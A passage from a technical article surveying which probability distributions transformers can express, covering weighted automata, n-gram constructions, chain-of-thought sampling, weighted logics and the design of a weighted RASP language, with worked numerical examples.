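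Converting a recogniser into an autoregressor can also make it much larger. The new program must determine, for each possible next symbol, whether any continuation would lead to an accepted string. In the paper's construction, the formula can grow exponentially. Yang and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time construction exists for a logic that can refer to the previous position and to all positions so far, unless P = PSPACE, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. The proof does not rule out short formulas that are hard to find.

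### Hidden choices and deterministic states

When weights are real numbers, hard-attention transformers match counter-free automata only if the automata are deterministic, meaning that the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. A nondeterministic automaton can move from one state to any of several others on the same symbol. Allowing nondeterminism does not change which languages counter-free automata recognise, because a deterministic automaton can keep track of the set of states that the nondeterministic one could be in.

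With real weights, the forecast depends on how likely each state is, so a set of possible states is not enough. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a nondeterministic automaton in which the letter "a" leads from the start to two states. One returns to itself on "a" with weight 1/2 and the other with weight 3/4. The two machines described earlier have this structure. Both machines remain possible after any number of a's, so the set stays the same even though the odds between the machines change with every letter.

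As with the two coins, the correct forecast takes infinitely many values, here rising from 0.625 towards 0.75 without reaching it. Therefore, no deterministic automaton or hard-attention autoregressor can match the distribution.

The paper's own proof relies on a condition from automata theory. Two states are siblings if the same string can lead to both, and twins if every loop on the same string has the same weight at both. A weighted automaton has a deterministic equivalent if all siblings are twins, but the two states in the example are siblings and not twins. Yang and colleagues state this condition only as sufficient, so failing it does not rule out a deterministic equivalent. The argument from infinitely many forecasts supplies the missing proof for the two machines.

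Their definition of a counter-free weighted automaton also has a problem. It requires that the weights between states eventually stop changing as a string is repeated. Read literally, this excludes their own example, because the weight of the first loop keeps halving. Droste and Gastin (2019), in *Aperiodic Weighted Automata and Weighted First-Order Logic*, apply the condition only to whether a transition exists, and the example is counter-free in that sense.

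The impossibility can matter very little in practice. An automaton that counts a's up to 20 and then stays in its last state gives a forecast within 0.00012 of the correct one on every string. But the two-coin distribution has no finite-state approximation that is accurate on every string.

Yang and colleagues say their results should be extended to more realistic transformers, with position embeddings or softmax attention whose precision grows slowly with input length. They also lack good techniques for proving that a real-weighted autoregressor cannot express a given distribution. Counting forecasts works for encoders with finitely many states, but not when the number of states can grow with the input.

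### Exact n-gram models

Other work starts from a familiar class of distributions and builds transformers that reproduce it. Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, do this for n-gram models, where the next symbol depends only on the previous n − 1 symbols (a bigram model has n = 2). Their transformers use position embeddings and average-hard attention.

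For a 4-gram model, one construction uses a single layer with three heads, each reading one of the last three symbols. Together, these identify a row in a table of next-symbol distributions. A second construction uses three layers with one head each. Every layer passes information forward by one position, so the last layer has all three symbols. Svete and Cotterell also give a construction with one head in one layer, where the head packs the recent symbols into a single vector and an MLP unpacks them. The number of bits then grows in proportion to the length of the string, whereas in the first two constructions it can grow with the logarithm of the length.

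These networks assign every string the same probability as the n-gram model, a property called weak equivalence. A RASP program can follow the first construction closely. For a trigram model, it needs one selector for the previous token, a variable that holds the pair of recent tokens, and a lookup table:

```
prev = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
history = pair(prev, tokens)
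logit_b = table_b[history]
```

As with the bigram table, the difficulty is size. The last representation in the construction has one dimension for each possible history, so a trigram model with a vocabulary of 50,000 needs about 2.5 billion dimensions, with 50,000 logits for each history.

The three constructions show that very different arrangements of heads and layers can compute the same distribution. As Svete and Cotterell point out, researchers therefore cannot use the positions that individual heads attend to to determine whether a trained network has learned an n-gram model.

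Svete and Cotterell's theorems do not cover ordinary softmax attention. A second result uses sparsemax attention, but it requires position embeddings that grow without limit. For softmax, they only conjecture that transformers can approximate language models whose average string length is finite.

### Simulating a weighted automaton

N-gram models have no hidden states. Rizvi, Lizaire and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers*, consider weighted automata with real weights, which include hidden Markov models. Such an automaton has an initial vector α and a matrix A(x) for each symbol x. After reading x₁ to xₜ, its state is the vector

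αᵀ A(x₁) A(x₂) … A(xₜ).

For the two machines, the state after "aaa" is (1/8, 9/32). Each entry is the probability that the corresponding machine was chosen and has written at least three a's. Their sum, 13/32, is the probability that the string begins with "aaa". Dividing by this sum gives the belief state, (4/13, 9/13). Weighting 1/2 and 3/4 by these beliefs gives the correct forecast of 0.673.

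Rizvi and colleagues compute the state by multiplying the matrices in a tree, rather than taking the obvious approach of using one layer per symbol. The first layer combines neighbouring pairs, the next combines the results into products of four, and so on. The number of layers grows with the logarithm of the length, so 1,000 symbols take about ten layers and a million take about twenty. The exact version uses hard attention and replaces each MLP with a layer that can multiply two vectors. A version with softmax attention and ordinary MLPs approximates the states to any chosen precision.

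The theorems provide a different transformer for each input length. A RASP program has a fixed number of operations, so this construction corresponds to a family of programs that get longer as the input does. The networks also output automaton states rather than next-token probabilities, so the division happens in a later step.

That division can magnify errors. The approximation theorem limits the absolute error in the states, but the states may shrink exponentially. After 50 a's, the two entries for the machines sum to less than 4 × 10⁻⁷. An error of one millionth would be larger than the state, and the forecast computed from it could be completely wrong. The theorem allows a smaller error for longer texts without adding layers or dimensions, but someone building a language model would have to choose that error according to the smallest state the input can produce.

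### Sampling the hidden state as a token

A program that draws random samples can handle hidden choices without tracking their probabilities. An ordinary transformer can get this randomness from outside, because each sampled token becomes part of its input. Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use these tokens as the program's random draws. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes intermediate results that are not part of its final answer.

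In their construction, every output token includes both a visible symbol and the current state of a probabilistic automaton. For the two machines, a generated string could be

(a, machine 2) (a, machine 2) (a, machine 2).

Once the first token has identified a machine, the next-token distribution depends only on the last token. The transformer needs no attention and works with a fixed number of bits. A simple filter then deletes the machine labels and leaves "aaa".

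The probability of the visible string is the sum of the probabilities of all the labelled strings that the filter turns into it. Two labelled strings become "aaa", with probabilities 1/16 and 9/128, which add up to the expected 17/128. Nowak and colleagues prove that this method works for every probabilistic finite automaton. They explain that without the labels, a language model with fixed precision can express only the deterministic ones.

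Generating text this way is easy, but computing the probability of a given visible text can require summing over a vast number of labelled versions of it. With two possible labels at each of 100 positions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ versions. For a finite automaton, one can avoid listing them by updating a vector of state probabilities, which is again what a deterministic program would do, but no such shortcut exists for chains of thought in general.

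A transformer with chain of thought and unbounded precision can reproduce the distribution of any probabilistic Turing machine. Conversely, a probabilistic Turing machine can reproduce the distribution of any such transformer that uses rational numbers. The machine may run forever, so the probabilities of finite strings may add up to less than one. Nowak and colleagues allow this, unlike Yang and colleagues. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but gives no way to train them.

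Yang and colleagues list this paper among studies of chain of thought that use only Boolean weights, and they ask which distributions real-weighted models with chain of thought can compute. But this paper's theorems are about probabilities, so they already answer at least part of that question.

### Weighted logics

Droste and Gastin's weighted first-order logic could serve as a model for a weighted programming language. It has a Boolean part, which tests conditions on positions in a string, and a weighted part, which uses those tests to choose weights, multiplies the weights over all positions, and adds different products together.

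If the end marker counts as the last symbol, the two machines have this formula for a string of a's:

```
  product over positions x of 1/2
+ product over positions x of
    (1/2 if x is first, else 3/4 if x holds "a", else 1/4)
```

For "aaa", this again gives 1/16 + 9/128. The sum has two terms because two paths through the automaton produce that string.

The main theorem relates the kinds of addition in a formula to the number of accepting paths per string. Formulas without addition match counter-free weighted automata with at most one path per string. Formulas that add a fixed number of products match those with a bounded number of paths, and formulas that also sum over positions match those where the number of paths can grow polynomially with the string's length. The equivalence holds for any set of weights because the logic collects the sequences of weights before combining them. For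 example, if weights add up along a path and the combining operation takes the maximum over paths, a formula can return the length of the longest block of a's.

Yang and colleagues note that their framework resembles the first layers of this logic, since it has Boolean formulas, weights that depend on them and products over positions. It has no sums over hidden histories, but a formula without such sums can still define some distributions that a hard-attention autoregressor cannot. Suppose machine 1 finishes its string with "b" and machine 2 with "c". Every complete string now has only one history, so a formula without sums can give its probability. Before the last symbol, the machine is still unknown, and the correct forecasts take infinitely many values as before. The formula avoids this difficulty because the weight of an early position can depend on later symbols, which an autoregressor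 has not yet received.

A weighted formula therefore assigns weights to complete strings. To predict the next token, a program would have to add up, for each candidate, the weights of all completions that begin with it, then divide by the total over all candidates. The logic does not guarantee that these sums are finite.

### What a weighted RASP would have to specify

Searches of research preprints found no implemented weighted or probabilistic RASP, and no compiler from probabilistic programs to transformer weights. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) lists two other languages that map to transformer weights, ALTA (which has its own compiler) and PSL, but doesn't describe either as probabilistic. The designer of a weighted or probabilistic RASP would have to settle at least four matters.

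A selector could hold semiring weights, and a new operation could multiply each position's value by its weight and add the results. Suppose the program looks for "a" in "a b a". With Boolean weights it returns "true", and with natural-number weights of 1 it returns the count, 2, as the counting operation in *Counting Like Transformers* does. With real weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 for the three positions, it returns 5/4. Dividing by the total weight, 7/4, gives 5/7, the softmax average for scores of −ln 4, −ln 2 and 0. Ordinary attention is a ratio of two weighted sums, so the language would need division as well as the semiring operations to express it.

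*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) defines a general class of programs that might include such an operation. In these "linear RASP programs", each operation can use only earlier operations and the positions up to the current one. LTL and C-RASP both belong to this class but use different operators to combine positions. The paper uses linear RASP programs to recognise languages, so the class would still need real-valued operators and a different kind of output.

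The designer has to decide whether to normalise weights over next tokens or over complete strings. A softmax at each step guarantees a distribution over next tokens, but it does not always guarantee that strings end. It also cannot give a token a probability of exactly zero unless that token's logit is minus infinity. Nowak and colleagues avoid this restriction by using sparsemax for the output.

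**Precision.** Two programs with the same meaning in exact arithmetic can behave differently on a computer. In the first program for the two machines, `r` exceeds the largest 64-bit floating-point number after about 1,750 letters. The formula then divides infinity by infinity and returns no valid probability, while the equivalent formula 0.75 − 0.25/(1 + r) correctly returns 0.75. A compiler would need rules for overflow and rounding, because the number of bits affects which distributions a transformer can express.

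**Equivalence.** Testing a compiler requires a definition of when two distributions are the same. Under weak equivalence, they must assign the same probability to every string. By a classical theorem, two weighted automata with real weights and with m and n states are weakly equivalent if they agree on all strings shorter than m + n, so checking finitely many strings is enough. For programs as powerful as Turing machines, no algorithm can decide weak equivalence in general.

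Exact equality would also reject the automaton that counts only to 20, although its forecasts are almost perfect. An approximate test could limit the KL divergence, but the designer would have to state whether the limit applies to each token or to the whole string. The divergence between two distributions over strings is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so an average error of 0.001 nats per token becomes 1 nat over 1,000 tokens. The average can also be small when rare strings have large errors, so a separate limit on the worst forecast may be necessary.

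Jiang and colleagues verify Boolean C-RASP programs automatically, which could already help with part of this. Suppose two C-RASP programs each use their Boolean variables to select one of finitely many next-token distributions from a table. A third program could return "true" whenever the two selected distributions differ. This check is Boolean even though the tables contain probabilities, because it depends only on which entries the first two programs select. Proving that the third program never returns "true" would prove that the first two give the same next-token distribution after every prefix.
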